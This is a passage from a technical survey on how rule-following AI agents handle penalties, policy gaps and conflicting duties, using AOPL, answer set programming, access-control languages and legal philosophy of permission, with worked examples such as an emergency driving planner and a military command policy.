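In their main example, a car has to get from location 6 to location 10. Driving between neighbouring locations takes 5 time units above 55 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds, whatever the distance. A stop takes 2 units. In an emergency, the planner chooses this route:

| Stretch | Speed (mph) | Limit (mph) | Time units | Penalty points |
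|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 3 for a "Do not enter" sign, 3 for speeding |
| 8 to 7 | 85 | 45 | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| 7 to 9 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 3 for speeding |
| 9 to 10 | 85 | 25 | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| Total | | | 30 | 15 |

Without an emergency, the car takes the longer route through locations 11, 12, 14 and 13, and waits at 14 for a stopped school bus. The five drives and the stop take 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 time units and incur no penalty points. Breaking rules saves 37 units, more than half of that journey time.

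The example also shows how much the plan depends on the numbers. The speeding penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so on the last stretch 65 mph would have added the same points and taken the same time as 85, and nothing favored the lower speed. On the two stretches with a 15 mph limit, 65 mph would have saved 5 units each without adding a point. The emergency plan therefore isn't the fastest available, unless the program contains a restriction that the paper doesn't mention.

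### Slower planning, better driving

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with the one from 2023 on 14 scenarios in a building and 13 in the city. These are the ranges of average computing times across both modes:

| Scenarios | 2023 planner | Penalty planner | Penalty planner after a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in the building | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.15–0.42 s | not reported |
| 10 in the city, with 6 possible speeds | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
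| 3 in the city, with 11 possible speeds | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

In the building, the new planner was faster, probably because it didn't have to calculate shares, and its plans were as long as the old planner's in every scenario. In the city it was slower because it had to choose a good speed for every stretch of road. When Tummala and Inclezan raised the number of speeds from six to eight in the first ten city scenarios, the average time rose from 4.2 to 9.0 seconds without an emergency and from 4.3 to 9.8 seconds with one. They write that the non-emergency mode is more sensitive to extra speeds, but in these scenarios the average time rose slightly more with an emergency.

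For the speed-up, they made a rule apply at a given step only if the agent could physically perform the action at that step. This also fixes a fault in the printed rules. The pedestrian rule requires the agent to stop at location L whenever people are crossing there, even if the agent is somewhere else. Without this change, the agent would be penalized for failing to stop at a place where it isn't.

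The old planner found plans faster but drove worse. Because it considered only the number of steps, it could choose 5 mph in a 25 mph zone, and almost any speed in risky mode. In six city scenarios, its risky plans were shorter than the new planner's emergency plans, which Tummala and Inclezan attribute to the new agent's stops for pedestrians and school buses. The new plans are more sensible, but the comparison uses criteria that only the new planner was built to meet.

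### Harm to people, and who sets the numbers

A 3-point penalty wouldn't protect a pedestrian from an agent in a hurry. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for breaking the rules about pedestrians and school buses to a special value, such as 50, and add a constraint:

```
← add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).
```

This constraint discards every plan that incurs such a penalty at any step. In an emergency, time takes priority over the 50-point penalty, so only the constraint provides protection. If every possible plan would harm someone, as in the trolley problem, the constraint leaves the agent without a plan. The controller can then replace the constraint with an instruction to minimize these violations before considering time or other penalties.

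The constraint covers only the rules that someone has marked. In one city scenario, the emergency agent drives at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone toward a location where pedestrians are crossing, stops for them and then drives on. This is an improvement on the 2023 planner's risky agent, which doesn't stop. But approaching a crossing at 85 mph also endangers people, and the planner treats it as ordinary speeding.

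Tummala and Inclezan want domain experts and ethicists to set the penalties, and offer their three-point scale only as an illustration. Even when the penalties are reasonable, adding them up can give results that nobody intended. In Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler, the penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, while the penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference is 3, because that does less damage to the hospital. If the program simply totals the points, it will leave a shift one nurse short, for 6 points, rather than ignore three preferences, for 9.

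Jones and colleagues found a subtler problem with numerical trade-offs. In another simulation, a sailor goes missing overboard while their ship is under urgent orders to return to port. The ship can search until it runs low on fuel. They ran 1,000 simulated cases with different safety margins and weights for the rescue and the return. Some settings looked like a good compromise, but they sometimes made the ship turn back after spotting the sailor, which most people would consider a breach of duty. A policy of never abandoning a sailor once spotted did nearly as well on both goals.

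Changing the weights wouldn't express this duty, because it depends on whether the ship has spotted the sailor. A penalty statement can't express it directly either, since its condition can't include facts that change. An AOPL author would have to write a separate obligation to rescue a sailor who has been spotted, and set a high penalty for breaking it or protect it with a constraint.

### Rankings, exceptions and exchange rates

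A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by ranking rules instead of giving each one a numerical penalty. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, sorts driving rules into groups whose priorities can change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, making progress can come before following the road layout, so it may briefly drive against traffic. A strict ranking would also prevent many small violations from together outweighing a serious one, as they do in the nurse scheduler.

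Another option is to write emergencies into the rules. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) encodes traffic rules in a restricted form of English. When an ambulance crosses a red light, a monitor records a potential violation, and a second component classifies it as mitigated instead of punishable. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a similar system by Manas and Paschke with layers of exceptions. If a car makes an illegal manoeuvre to avoid an accident, the log shows both the broken rule and the exception that excused it.

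Written exceptions let the rule makers decide in advance which violations are excusable, whereas penalties let the agent break any rule that no hard constraint protects if doing so gives it a better plan. Exceptions are easier to defend afterward, and AOPL's defaults can already express them. Penalties are easiest to justify in emergencies for which nobody wrote an exception.

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) presents a related method for agents that learn by trial and error. If someone introduces a new rule after training, an answer set program looks a few steps ahead and can override the agent's learned choices. One version minimizes violations first and uses the agent's preferences only to choose between equally compliant plans. The other subtracts penalties from the expected reward, so the agent may break a rule if the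 reward is large enough. Adam and Eiter used the second version in their experiments so that the agent wouldn't get stuck when it had no compliant plan.

They tested it on Pac-Man with a new rule against eating ghosts. On the largest map, the trained agent ate an average of 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81% of its games. With a planner that looked six steps ahead, it ate 0.03 ghosts per game and won 88%, but its average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212. Planning took at most 54 milliseconds on average, so weighing violations can be fast enough for a video game if the planner looks only a short way ahead.

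### Using penalties to explain a decision

Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler also uses penalties to explain its decisions. Of its twenty policies, one is against understaffing, one normally requires consecutive days off, and eighteen are about individual nurses' preferences. When a user questions a decision, the scheduler lists the penalties in the alternative schedule as the reasons for its choice.

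For example, a user asks why a nurse named Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. The program gives him that shift and finds that another nurse, Yanni, would have to work at night against her wishes, which adds a penalty of 3 points. It then reports that every schedule with Howard on the day shift would violate some policy. However, the solver couldn't finish this search. The program stops waiting after five seconds without a new schedule and uses the latest one. A schedule with no violations might still exist, so the explanation could be false. A note warns users that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that one might violate none.

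In the survey of twelve people, nine understood the explanation about Howard at once and three had to reread it. Two had to reread the explanation about Zelda's Saturday off, and one said it made no sense. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding at 4.3 on average for Howard and 4.4 for Zelda. They found the explanations fairly clear but had no way to tell whether they were correct.

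### Why the policy needs checking first

Tummala and Inclezan state that their program is guaranteed to find the best plan for its mode if the policy is consistent and unambiguous. Otherwise, the penalties can stop working. In the example of the colonel who authorized a mission, two unranked defaults govern taking command. Suppose that breaking the prohibition carries a penalty of 3 points. The prohibition applies in one answer set and the permission in the other. The solver looks for the lowest total across all answer sets, so it would settle every such ambiguity in the agent's favour. If taking command helps the plan, the solver chooses the answer set with the permission, and the colonel takes command with no penalty and no recorded violation.

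A contradiction has the opposite effect. If both rules are strict, the reified program derives both verdicts, and the colonel incurs a 3-point penalty for something the policy expressly permits. Inclezan's checker can find both faults beforehand, but the policy's author must repair them.

The guarantee holds even if the policy has gaps, but gaps matter here too. An underspecified action breaks no authorization rule, so it incurs no penalty unless it conflicts with a duty. If the policy fails to prohibit a dangerous shortcut, a planner that searches for the plan with the lowest penalty is likely to find it.

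## What an agent should do when the rules are silent

A planner that weighs penalties assigns none to unregulated actions, which in effect permits them. Cedar denies these actions. AOPL classifies them as neither permitted nor forbidden and leaves the decision to the agent's designer, who can treat them as permitted, treat them as forbidden, keep "unspecified" as a separate category, or have the agent ask a person.

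### One captain, four readings

Suppose a captain wants to command a mission that someone else authorized, a case on which the military policy is silent.

The choice of reading affects most of the ten-officer unit described earlier. If a single lower-ranking officer authorized each of the five missions, and the colonel's exception is preferred, the 50 combinations of officer and mission come out as follows:

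| Reading of silence | The captain | All 50 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | may take command | 45 permitted, 5 forbidden |
| Forbidden | may not take command | 5 permitted, 45 forbidden |
| Separate answer | gets no decision until another policy or program supplies one | 5 permitted, 5 forbidden, 40 unspecified |
| Ask a person | waits for a superior's answer | 5 permitted, 5 forbidden, up to 40 questions |

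The policy's wording suggests that silence means permission. If silence meant prohibition, nobody could authorize a mission and no captain could command one, so the rule against captains commanding missions they have authorized would be redundant.

But treating silence as permission allows too much. It would let a lieutenant take over a mission that already has a commander, because no rule covers that. The policy's author probably wouldn't want the same verdict in all 40 cases.

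### Weak and strong permission

Philosophers of law have long argued about whether an act is permitted just because nobody has forbidden it. Von Wright (1963), in the chapter *The Analysis of Norms* of *Norm and Action*, distinguishes two senses of "permitted". An act is *weakly permitted* if the authority hasn't forbidden it. It is *strongly permitted* if it is also subject to a norm, which roughly means the authority considered the act and decided to allow it. Every strongly permitted act is therefore also weakly permitted, but not vice versa.

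The distinction exists because nobody can list every possible act. People acquire new skills and set up new institutions, and a lawmaker can't have decided about something that nobody could yet do. An AI agent that gets a new tool is in a similar position. Von Wright concludes that weak permissions aren't norms.

In the military policy, the colonel has strong permission to take command, while the captain has only weak permission. Gelfond and Lobo distinguish strong from weak compliance in the same way.

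Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, gives a formal version. Let P(A) mean that A may be done, and let N(…) mean that something follows from what the authority has ruled. In this notation:

- strong permission is N P(A), so the rulings imply that A may be done;
- prohibition is N ¬P(A), so the rulings imply that A may not be done;
- weak permission is ¬N ¬P(A), so the rulings don't imply that A may not be done.

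N ¬P(A) is a prohibition, while ¬N P(A) means only that the authority hasn't permitted A. Answer set programming makes the same distinction with its two negations, ¬permitted(e) and "not permitted(e)".

Strong permissions also differ in what they require of other people. Von Wright calls a permission a *toleration* if the authority merely undertakes not to interfere, a *right* if others may not hinder the act, and a *claim* if others must make the act possible. AOPL's "permitted" is only a toleration. Even the colonel's express permission doesn't oblige the current commander to hand over the mission, so a policy author who wants to require the handover has to add a separate obligation.

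### Closing a gap in name only

The standard modern account of legal gaps comes from *Normative Systems* (1971), by the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. As Jorge Luis Rodríguez summarizes it, a case is a gap if the system doesn't connect it with any of the possible solutions. If the possible solutions are "permitted" and "forbidden", the captain's case is a gap.

A traditional reply is that the law has no gaps, because whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this the principle of prohibition and distinguish a weak and a strong version. Navarro (2013) defends their analysis against later critics in *Lagunas, permisos y discreción*. The weak version states that an act the system doesn't forbid is weakly permitted. This is true by definition, but it only repeats that no rule forbids the captain to take command. The strong version states that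 if the system doesn't forbid an act, it contains a norm permitting it. That would settle the captain's case, but it is true only of systems without gaps, so it can't show that a system has none.

In *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, Navarro (2024) describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that when the law is silent, a closure rule that is true by definition prevents a gap. On this view, if one person claims a service from another and no law grants a right to it, the court must reject the claim. Navarro objects that a rule that amounts to "an act is not prohibited if and only if it is not prohibited" can't decide any case. Navarro also argues that any duty judges have to reject unsupported claims must come from a legal source, not from the meaning of "permitted".

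The captain's case supports the first objection. If the captain claims the command, no rule supports the claim, so Raz's approach would reject it. If another officer demands that the captain stand down, no rule supports that demand either. The outcome depends on which officer has to cite a rule, and a definition of "permitted" doesn't settle that. Bulygin (2002) argues that Raz's argument assumes its conclusion, and that whether a legal system is complete is an empirical question. Whether a policy is complete is also an empirical question, so someone has to compare its rules with the cases that can arise.

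An authority can close a gap by adding a norm. For von Wright, "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" can be a real permission with a very broad content, which a given legal order may or may not include. In AOPL the author could add a default with no condition:

```
d0(C,M): normally permitted(assume_comm(C,M))
```

The captain now has a strong permission, but the new default conflicts with d1, the default against commanding a mission one has authorized. For a captain who authorized the mission, the two defaults are opposed and unranked, so a case that used to have a clear answer becomes ambiguous. In a passage that Guarinoni quotes, Alchourrón and Bulygin require a closure rule to make the system complete without introducing new inconsistencies. Adding prefer(d1(C,M), d0(C,M)) meets this requirement here. Making the new permission strict would be worse than leaving it unranked, because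 it would override d1 and let all officers command missions they had authorized.

The opposite closure rule, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", forbids both an act and refraining from it if an authority has permitted neither. The captain would then break the rules whether or not they took command. Von Wright avoids this contradiction by applying the rule only to acts, not to refraining from them. AOPL's "permitted" and Cedar's requests also apply only to acts, so denying by default does not cause this contradiction in either language.

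One can also accept that the rules have gaps but deny that any case goes undecided. Andrea Barca describes an argument by Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón that the norms for how judges decide are always complete, even if the norms for everyone else are not. Software engineers build systems on the same pattern. Cedar's engine, for example, denies by default any request that no rule covers. This default guarantees a decision about the captain, but it is not evidence of what the policy's author would have wanted.

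### A default for each object

In *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations* (1997), Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian criticized Thomas Woo and Simon Lam's proposal to write authorizations in default logic, a logic for rules with exceptions. They objected that such rules might be silent on a request, neither authorizing nor denying it, that the proposal had no method for resolving conflicts, and that default logic was computationally intractable in general.

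Their own language reaches a decision in stages. A security officer states authorizations with the predicate *cando*, and further rules derive more of them, written *dercando*. Resolution rules then settle conflicts and gaps with the predicate *do*, and access control rules produce the final decision, *grant*. The default can differ from one object to the next, as in this example with two files, where s is a user or group and a is an action:

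```
do(file1, s, +a) ← dercando(file1, s, +a).
do(file2, s, +a) ← ¬dercando(file2, s, -a).
```

The plus sign marks a permission and the minus sign a prohibition. Access to file1 requires a positive authorization, so it is denied when the rules are silent. Access to file2 requires only the absence of a negative authorization, so in the same situation it is allowed. The military policy could likewise allow anyone to take command unless forbidden, while requiring express permission for something riskier.

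The language can also check that every request gets a decision:

```
error() ← ¬grant(o,u,R,+a) & ¬grant(o,u,R,-a).
```

This rule reports an error if the policy neither allows nor denies action a on object o for user u acting in the roles R. A second rule reports an error if the policy does both. Because the rules fall into layers, as in FORGE, the time needed to decide a request grows only linearly with the number of rules.

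Jajodia and colleagues apply the completeness check to final decisions, not to the authorizations behind them. If the policy writer includes a rule that denies everything not granted, the check can never fail, however many cases the writer forgot. Passing it shows that the policy has a default, but not that the default is right. To find forgotten cases, the writer would have to look one stage earlier, for requests with neither a positive nor a negative *dercando* authorization. The language keeps that information, whereas a system that reports only yes or no loses it.

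### Keeping silence as a fourth value

*Access Control via Belnap Logic*, by Bruns and Huth, presents PBel, a language in which a policy answers each request with *grant*, *deny*, *conflict* or *unspecified*. The final answer therefore still shows whether the rules conflicted or were silent. The simplest policies grant or deny requests that meet a condition and leave all others unspecified. Operators combine these into larger policies. The operator ⊕ combines the answers of two policies so that an unspecified answer adds nothing, a grant and a denial make a conflict, and a conflict remains a conflict whatever it is combined with. The operator > uses its second policy only where the first is unspecified.

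The order of the steps matters. In an example that Bruns and Huth adapt, a city wants to combine the policies of two libraries. One library lets the public into its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy doesn't cover the request. The city wants a definite answer and turns gaps and conflicts into denials, which it can do before or after pooling the policies:

| Procedure | First library | Second library | Pooled answer | Final answer |
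|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove gaps, then pool | grant | deny | conflict | deny |
| Pool, then remove gaps | grant | unspecified | grant | grant |

An agent that treats silence as denial too early counts the lack of a coatroom as an objection to using one. Likewise, if the base had a second policy that let captains command training missions, the military policy's silence should not count against that permission. This is the best argument for giving silence a separate value, and it applies whenever several teams each write rules for their own area.

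To check a policy for gaps and conflicts, Bruns and Huth derive two ordinary logical formulas from it. The first, G, is true of the requests for which the policy contains a reason to grant, which means its answer is either grant or conflict. The second, D, is true of those for which it contains a reason to deny. The policy has no gaps if every request satisfies G or D, and no conflicts if no request satisfies both. A standard solver can test both conditions and produce a counterexample if one fails.

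The military policy's two rules about command make a short example:

```
policy = (grant if colonel) ⊕ (deny if authorized)
G = colonel
D = authorized
```

"Colonel or authorized" is false for an officer, such as the captain, who is not a colonel and did not authorize the mission, so the policy has a gap. "Colonel and authorized" is true for the colonel who authorized the mission, so the policy also has a conflict. Replacing ⊕ with > gives the colonel's permission priority, which removes the conflict but leaves the gap.

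Bruns and Huth ran this check on a firewall policy from the University of Alberta. Its six rules let through valid outgoing packets and certain kinds of incoming ones, then block "all other (incoming) packets". They found that no rule covers *invalid* outgoing packets. The gap disappears if one assumes that all outgoing packets are valid, but someone has to confirm that this is true of the network.

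Their encoding also contains a small error that the check could not have found. The written policy admits four types of ICMP packet, which carry network status messages, but the formal rule omits one of them, type 11. The last rule blocks all remaining incoming packets, so an ordinary type 11 packet is denied. Without that default denial, the packet would have shown up as unspecified, which would have exposed the forgotten permission.

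### Asking a person

An agent still can't act on "unspecified". PBel lets an author pass undecided requests to another policy, and a designer could pass them to a duty officer instead. This resembles judicial discretion in law, where Alchourrón and Bulygin hold that the judge has to choose when the law has a gap. To refer requests, the agent needs silence kept as a separate value, because if it sees only permissions and denials, it can't tell which ones to refer.

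A superior can use facts that no rule mentions, such as whether the captain has led a similar mission before. The policy's author can then turn the answer into a new rule so the question doesn't come up again. But until the answer arrives, waiting has the same effect as a temporary denial, which may be the most harmful choice available if the mission has lost its commander under fire. One person can also answer only a limited number of questions carefully, and the ten-officer unit could produce 40 just about taking command.

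### Would a planner avoid the silent action?

Inclezan warns that an agent may never select an action that the policy's author forgot to permit. Inclezan doesn't test this with an experiment, but one can reason through how it applies to the planners that the same group built.

Suppose a planner must put someone in command of a mission. The captain is on site and can take command in one step, but the policy is silent on that step. A colonel could travel to the site and then take command, and the policy expressly permits both steps. Neither plan incurs a penalty.

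| Planner | If a colonel can come | If no colonel can come |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid: only expressly permitted actions | colonel | no plan |
| Safe: highest share of permitted actions, then shortest plan | colonel | captain |
| Normal: shortest plan without forbidden actions | captain | captain |
| Penalty planner: fewest points, then least time | captain | captain |

The argument holds for the paranoid planner, which would leave the mission without a commander. It partly holds for the safe planner, which passes over the captain only if another plan has a larger share of permitted actions. The cautious agent in the earlier example of four routes between two rooms behaved this way. The argument fails for the normal and penalty planners, provided the captain's plan is faster.

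Those two planners run the opposite risk, because they choose the captain whether the author forgot a permission or a prohibition. Inclezan's conclusion that authors should know about gaps therefore holds for all four planners, but an unnoticed gap makes a cautious agent lose useful options, while a less cautious one may do something the author would have ruled out.

### Evidence for choosing a reading

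The choice between permission and prohibition depends on how often each would be wrong and how much the mistakes would cost. Let q be the share of silent cases in which the author, if asked, would have forbidden the action. Let H be the harm from an action that should not have happened, and B the loss from refraining when the action would have been fine. Then the average costs per silent case are:

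- treating silence as permission: q × H
- treating silence as prohibition: (1 − q) × B
- asking a person who answers correctly: c, the cost of the interruption and the delay

Permission has a lower expected loss than prohibition if q is less than B / (B + H). Suppose the author would have forbidden 8 of the 40 silent combinations, so that q is 20%. If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, the expected loss per case is 0.2 for permission and 0.8 for prohibition. If a wrongful takeover is instead nine times as bad as a missed one, the expected loss from permission rises to 1.8, while prohibition stays at 0.8. Asking is then the best choice if its expected loss is less than 0.8.

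All of these quantities can be estimated. A checker can list the silent cases, and the policy author can judge a random sample of them to estimate q. If the system already denies by default, Cedar's records of denials not caused by a prohibition can also help, though they omit actions that agents never requested. The harm from each kind of mistake has to be estimated from incidents and failed tasks in the particular use. It will differ between a calendar assistant and a system that moves money, and often between two actions of the same agent, so Jajodia and colleagues' separate defaults make more sense than one for the whole system.

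A direct experiment would be better still. FORGE lets the operator choose the default, so a team could run the same agents on the same tasks and attacks under both settings, then compare how many tasks the agents complete and how many harmful actions they take under each. The published FORGE results don't isolate the effect of the default because they compare different sets of rules.

An estimate of q also goes out of date when the agent gets a new tool, because the tool adds actions that the author had not considered when judging the sample. For those actions, asking the author has an advantage at first, since the answers show how often the author would say no.

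## When an agent must do what it may not do

If the policy is silent about taking command, a captain can wait for an answer, but not if a superior has already ordered the captain to do it. Inclezan adds a fourth sentence to the military policy, under which an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it:

```
obl(assume_comm(C,M)) if ordered_by_superior(C,M)
```

Suppose a captain authorized a mission and then receives an order to command it. Sentence 1 produces ¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)), and sentence 4 produces obl(assume_comm(c,m)). The captain violates the policy whether or not they take command. Craven and colleagues call this kind of clash a *modality conflict*.

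A solver does not flag this conflict as an inconsistency, because in AOPL ¬permitted(e) contradicts only permitted(e), and ¬obl(e) contradicts only obl(e). One answer set can therefore contain both the duty, obl(e), and the prohibition, ¬permitted(e). If the colonel's exception is preferred, the extended policy is consistent and categorical.

Gelfond and Lobo included no rule in AOPL to connect the predicates for obligation and permission. Merhout and Inclezan say that AOPL and deontic logic differ in purpose. Deontic logic starts from general axioms about obligation and permission, whereas AOPL is a practical language that represents norms as predicates over actions and states.

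When the predicates for permission and obligation are separate, a clash about one mission doesn't affect the verdicts on other missions. Separation also helps control access. If every obligation implied a permission, anyone who could write an obligation rule could also grant access, which an organization may want to leave to its security team. But with separate predicates, a policy can pass the consistency check even though an agent has no way to obey it.

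### Eight cases and three levels of urgency

The earlier audit had four cases, depending on whether the officer is a colonel and whether they authorized the mission. Orders double the number. With sentence 2 preferred to sentence 1, the results are:

| Colonel? | Authorized the mission? | Ordered to command it? | Permission | Duty | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permitted | must command | none |
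| yes | yes | no | permitted | none | none |
| yes | no | yes | permitted | must command | none |
| yes | no | no | permitted | none | none |
| no | yes | yes | forbidden | must command | **level 1**: sentences 1 and 4 |
| no | yes | no | forbidden | none | none |
| no | no | yes | no verdict | must command | **level 3**: sentence 4 |
| no | no | no | no verdict | none | none |

The levels are Inclezan's, and they rank clashes by how urgently the author should reconsider the rules:

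- Level 1: the policy requires an action and forbids it. The agent cannot comply.
- Level 2: the policy permits an action but requires the agent to refrain from it. The agent can comply by refraining, but the permission is useless.
- Level 3: the policy requires an action without permitting or forbidding it. An agent that treats silence as permission can comply, but one that does only what the policy expressly permits cannot.

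Level 2 doesn't occur here because no rule requires anyone to refrain from taking command. In the ten-officer unit, where lower-ranking officers authorized all five missions, a superior could give 50 different orders to take command. Five would require something forbidden, 40 would require something the policy doesn't cover, and the other five, all to the colonel, would cause no warning.

The program that detects level 3 clashes has a misprint. Its conclusion includes a second rule, R2, that does not appear in its condition, so a solver would reject the program. There is no second rule, because in a level 3 clash no authorization rule applies.

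The warnings also depend on how sentences 1 and 2 are encoded. If both are strict, a colonel who authorized the mission and has orders to command it triggers a level 1 warning as well as the contradiction between those sentences. If both are unranked defaults, the warning appears in only one of the two answer sets, so a checker that examines only one might miss it.

Two duties can also conflict with each other. Suppose another rule requires officers to stay out of command if a superior tells them to stand down:

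```
obl(¬assume_comm(C,M)) if told_to_stand_down(C,M)
```

If two superiors give a captain opposite orders, the program derives both obl(assume_comm(c,m)) and obl(¬assume_comm(c,m)). AOPL doesn't treat these as contradictory either, although the captain will violate one of them whatever he or she does. Inclezan calls a policy that entails both a *conflicting obligation policy* and wants the checker to report it as it would an inconsistency.

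### Choosing a repair

A report of a level 1 clash tells the author that sentences 1 and 4 conflict, but not which should give way. The possible repairs have different side effects on officers with orders to take command:

| Repair | Captain who authorized the mission | Colonel who authorized the mission | Captain who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | must command, forbidden | must command, permitted | must command, no verdict |
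| Add a strict rule that permits command if ordered | must command, permitted | must command, permitted | must command, permitted |
| Make sentence 4 a default and prefer it to sentence 1 | must command, no verdict | must command, permitted | must command, no verdict |
| Make sentence 4 a default and prefer sentence 1 to it | no duty, forbidden | no duty, permitted | must command, no verdict |

The strict permission removes every clash, but it also lets any superior override the rule against commanding a mission one has authorized. Giving the order priority over the prohibition only turns a level 1 clash into a level 3 clash, because it disables the prohibition without creating a permission.

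Preferring the prohibition also releases the colonel from the order. Sentence 2 has overridden the prohibition, so the colonel may take command. But the condition of sentence 1 still holds, because the colonel authorized the mission, and so the preference cancels the duty.

### Treating the clash as an inconsistency

Meyer and Inclezan had dealt with these clashes differently in their 2021 architecture, APIA. An APIA agent works in a loop. It interprets its observations, finds an action that serves its current goal, attempts the action and observes the result. Its program contains two constraints, where I is the time step:

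```
← agent_action(A), obl(A,I), ¬permitted(A,I).
← agent_action(A), obl(neg(A),I), permitted(A,I).
```

They rule out every answer set with a level 1 or level 2 clash. Meyer and Inclezan also changed the translation of defaults so that a duty can block a default prohibition and a prohibition can block a default duty. The result for the captain who authorized the mission then depends on which rules are strict:

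| Prohibition | Duty to obey the order | Result in AOPL | Result in APIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | strict | must command, forbidden | no answer set |
| strict | default | must command, forbidden | no duty, forbidden |
| default | strict | must command, forbidden | must command, no verdict |
| default | default | must command, forbidden | two answer sets, one with the duty and one with the prohibition |

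In the military policy, the prohibition is a default and the order is strict, so APIA doesn't detect an inconsistency. It drops the prohibition, and the captain must take command. The policy's author made sentence 1 a default to allow an exception for colonels, but in APIA this also allows an order to override it for everyone else.

Meyer and Inclezan argue that if an agent is obligated to do something, it must also be permitted to do it. But their constraints only prevent an action from being both obligatory and prohibited, and don't derive the permission from the obligation. For example, a captain who is ordered to command a mission but didn't authorize it still has no express permission to command it.

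An APIA controller sets one mode for permissions and another for duties. An agent with the strict "paranoid" mode for permissions and the "subordinate" mode for duties, which requires it to fulfil every duty, would have no compliant way to obey an order to do what it may not do. The more flexible "permit omissions" mode lets an agent skip a required action if it has no other way to reach its goal, but never lets it do something it must refrain from. The "permit commissions" mode does the reverse.

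In one of the paper's examples, an agent called Alice wants to greet Bob, a supervisor, but a strict rule forbids interrupting busy supervisors. In paranoid mode, Alice waits. In "best effort" mode, which prefers compliant plans but accepts others if necessary, Alice greets Bob anyway, and her plan includes special actions that mark where it breaks the rules. Even best effort mode can't produce a plan if a strict duty conflicts with a strict prohibition, because the constraint then eliminates every answer set. The paper's worked examples involve only permissions and prohibitions, so they don't test the two constraints.

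Inclezan's later method reports the clash to the policy's author instead. Alves, Degtyarev and Fernández similarly add obligations to a general model that covers most well-known access-control schemes, so that administrators can check whether a combined policy is consistent.

Reporting a contradiction helps only if somebody runs the check and acts on the result. Otherwise, the agent has to deal with the contradiction. Tummala and Inclezan's penalty planner would compare the penalty for disobeying the order to take command with the penalty for violating the prohibition. An order that stays in force can incur a penalty at every step until the captain obeys, whereas taking command incurs only one. In a long plan, the planner might therefore obey the order even if the policy's author gave the prohibition a higher penalty.

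### If obligation implies permission

In *standard deontic logic*, obligation and permission are not independent. O(A) means that A is obligatory, and the logic defines the other two notions from it:

- A is permitted if its opposite isn't obligatory: P(A) = ¬O(¬A).
- A is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: F(A) = O(¬A).

Under an axiom called D, O(A) implies ¬O(¬A), so whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The usual justification refers to ideal worlds, in which everyone obeys all the rules. An action is obligatory if it happens in all ideal worlds and permitted if it happens in at least one. The logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so an obligatory action happens in at least one and is therefore permitted.

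If the military policy followed this logic, an order would give the captain permission to take command, and level 3 clashes would disappear. Level 1 and level 2 clashes would become contradictions, so an ordinary consistency check would find them.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to help their child in an emergency. The common-sense answer is that the child comes first. In standard deontic logic, however, the two obligations lead to a contradiction, and because any conclusion follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory.

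### Duties that arise from a violation

Axiom D also causes trouble for *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply only after someone has violated another rule. *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre) uses a standard example in which a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white.

Suppose one rule forbids fences and a second requires any fence to be white. The two rules make sense together, since the second limits the damage from breaking the first. But if someone builds a fence, it must be white, and because a white fence is a fence, standard deontic logic concludes that there must be a fence. This contradicts the first rule.

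Cabalar and colleagues add obligations and prohibitions to ASP with a weaker version of axiom D. A simplified program for the cottage, in which "white" means that there is a white fence, is:

```
forbidden(fence).
obligatory(white) ← fence, forbidden(fence).
obligatory(fence) ← obligatory(white).
← obligatory(fence), forbidden(fence), not fence, not ¬fence.
```

The last line is the weaker axiom. It rejects an answer set in which a fence is both obligatory and forbidden, but only if the program doesn't establish whether there is a fence. If the program includes the fact "fence", its only answer set contains the fence, the prohibition and both obligations. The owner has broken the prohibition, but the answer set still includes what the owner must do next.

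Now suppose another rule requires a fence at any cottage by the sea. If nobody has decided whether to build a fence at a seaside cottage, the program has no answer set, because the owner faces a dilemma in which either choice breaks a rule. Once the program includes either "fence" or "¬fence", the owner has broken one of the two rules, and the program has an answer set again.

The weaker axiom would also find the captain's level 1 clash, but only before the captain decides whether to take command, so a checker would have to leave that decision open. If it supplied a complete record that included the decision, the constraint would never apply and the checker would miss the clash.

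Treating the rule about white fences as an exception to the ban would cancel the ban. Cabalar and colleagues show why this matters by adding a fine for anyone who builds a forbidden fence. If building a white fence cancelled the ban, the owner wouldn't have to pay. In their system, the ban stays in the answer set and the fine follows from it.

Hatschka and colleagues use *weak constraints*, which a solver may violate at a penalty. They keep axiom D and require the agent to carry out every obligation in the answer set. When two duties conflict, the solver drops the less important one. In Plato's dilemma, helping the child has a higher priority than dinner, so the only optimal answer set contains the duty to help. If the captain's order and prohibition had equal priority, there would be two optimal answer sets, so the policy's author would still have to rank the order against the prohibition.

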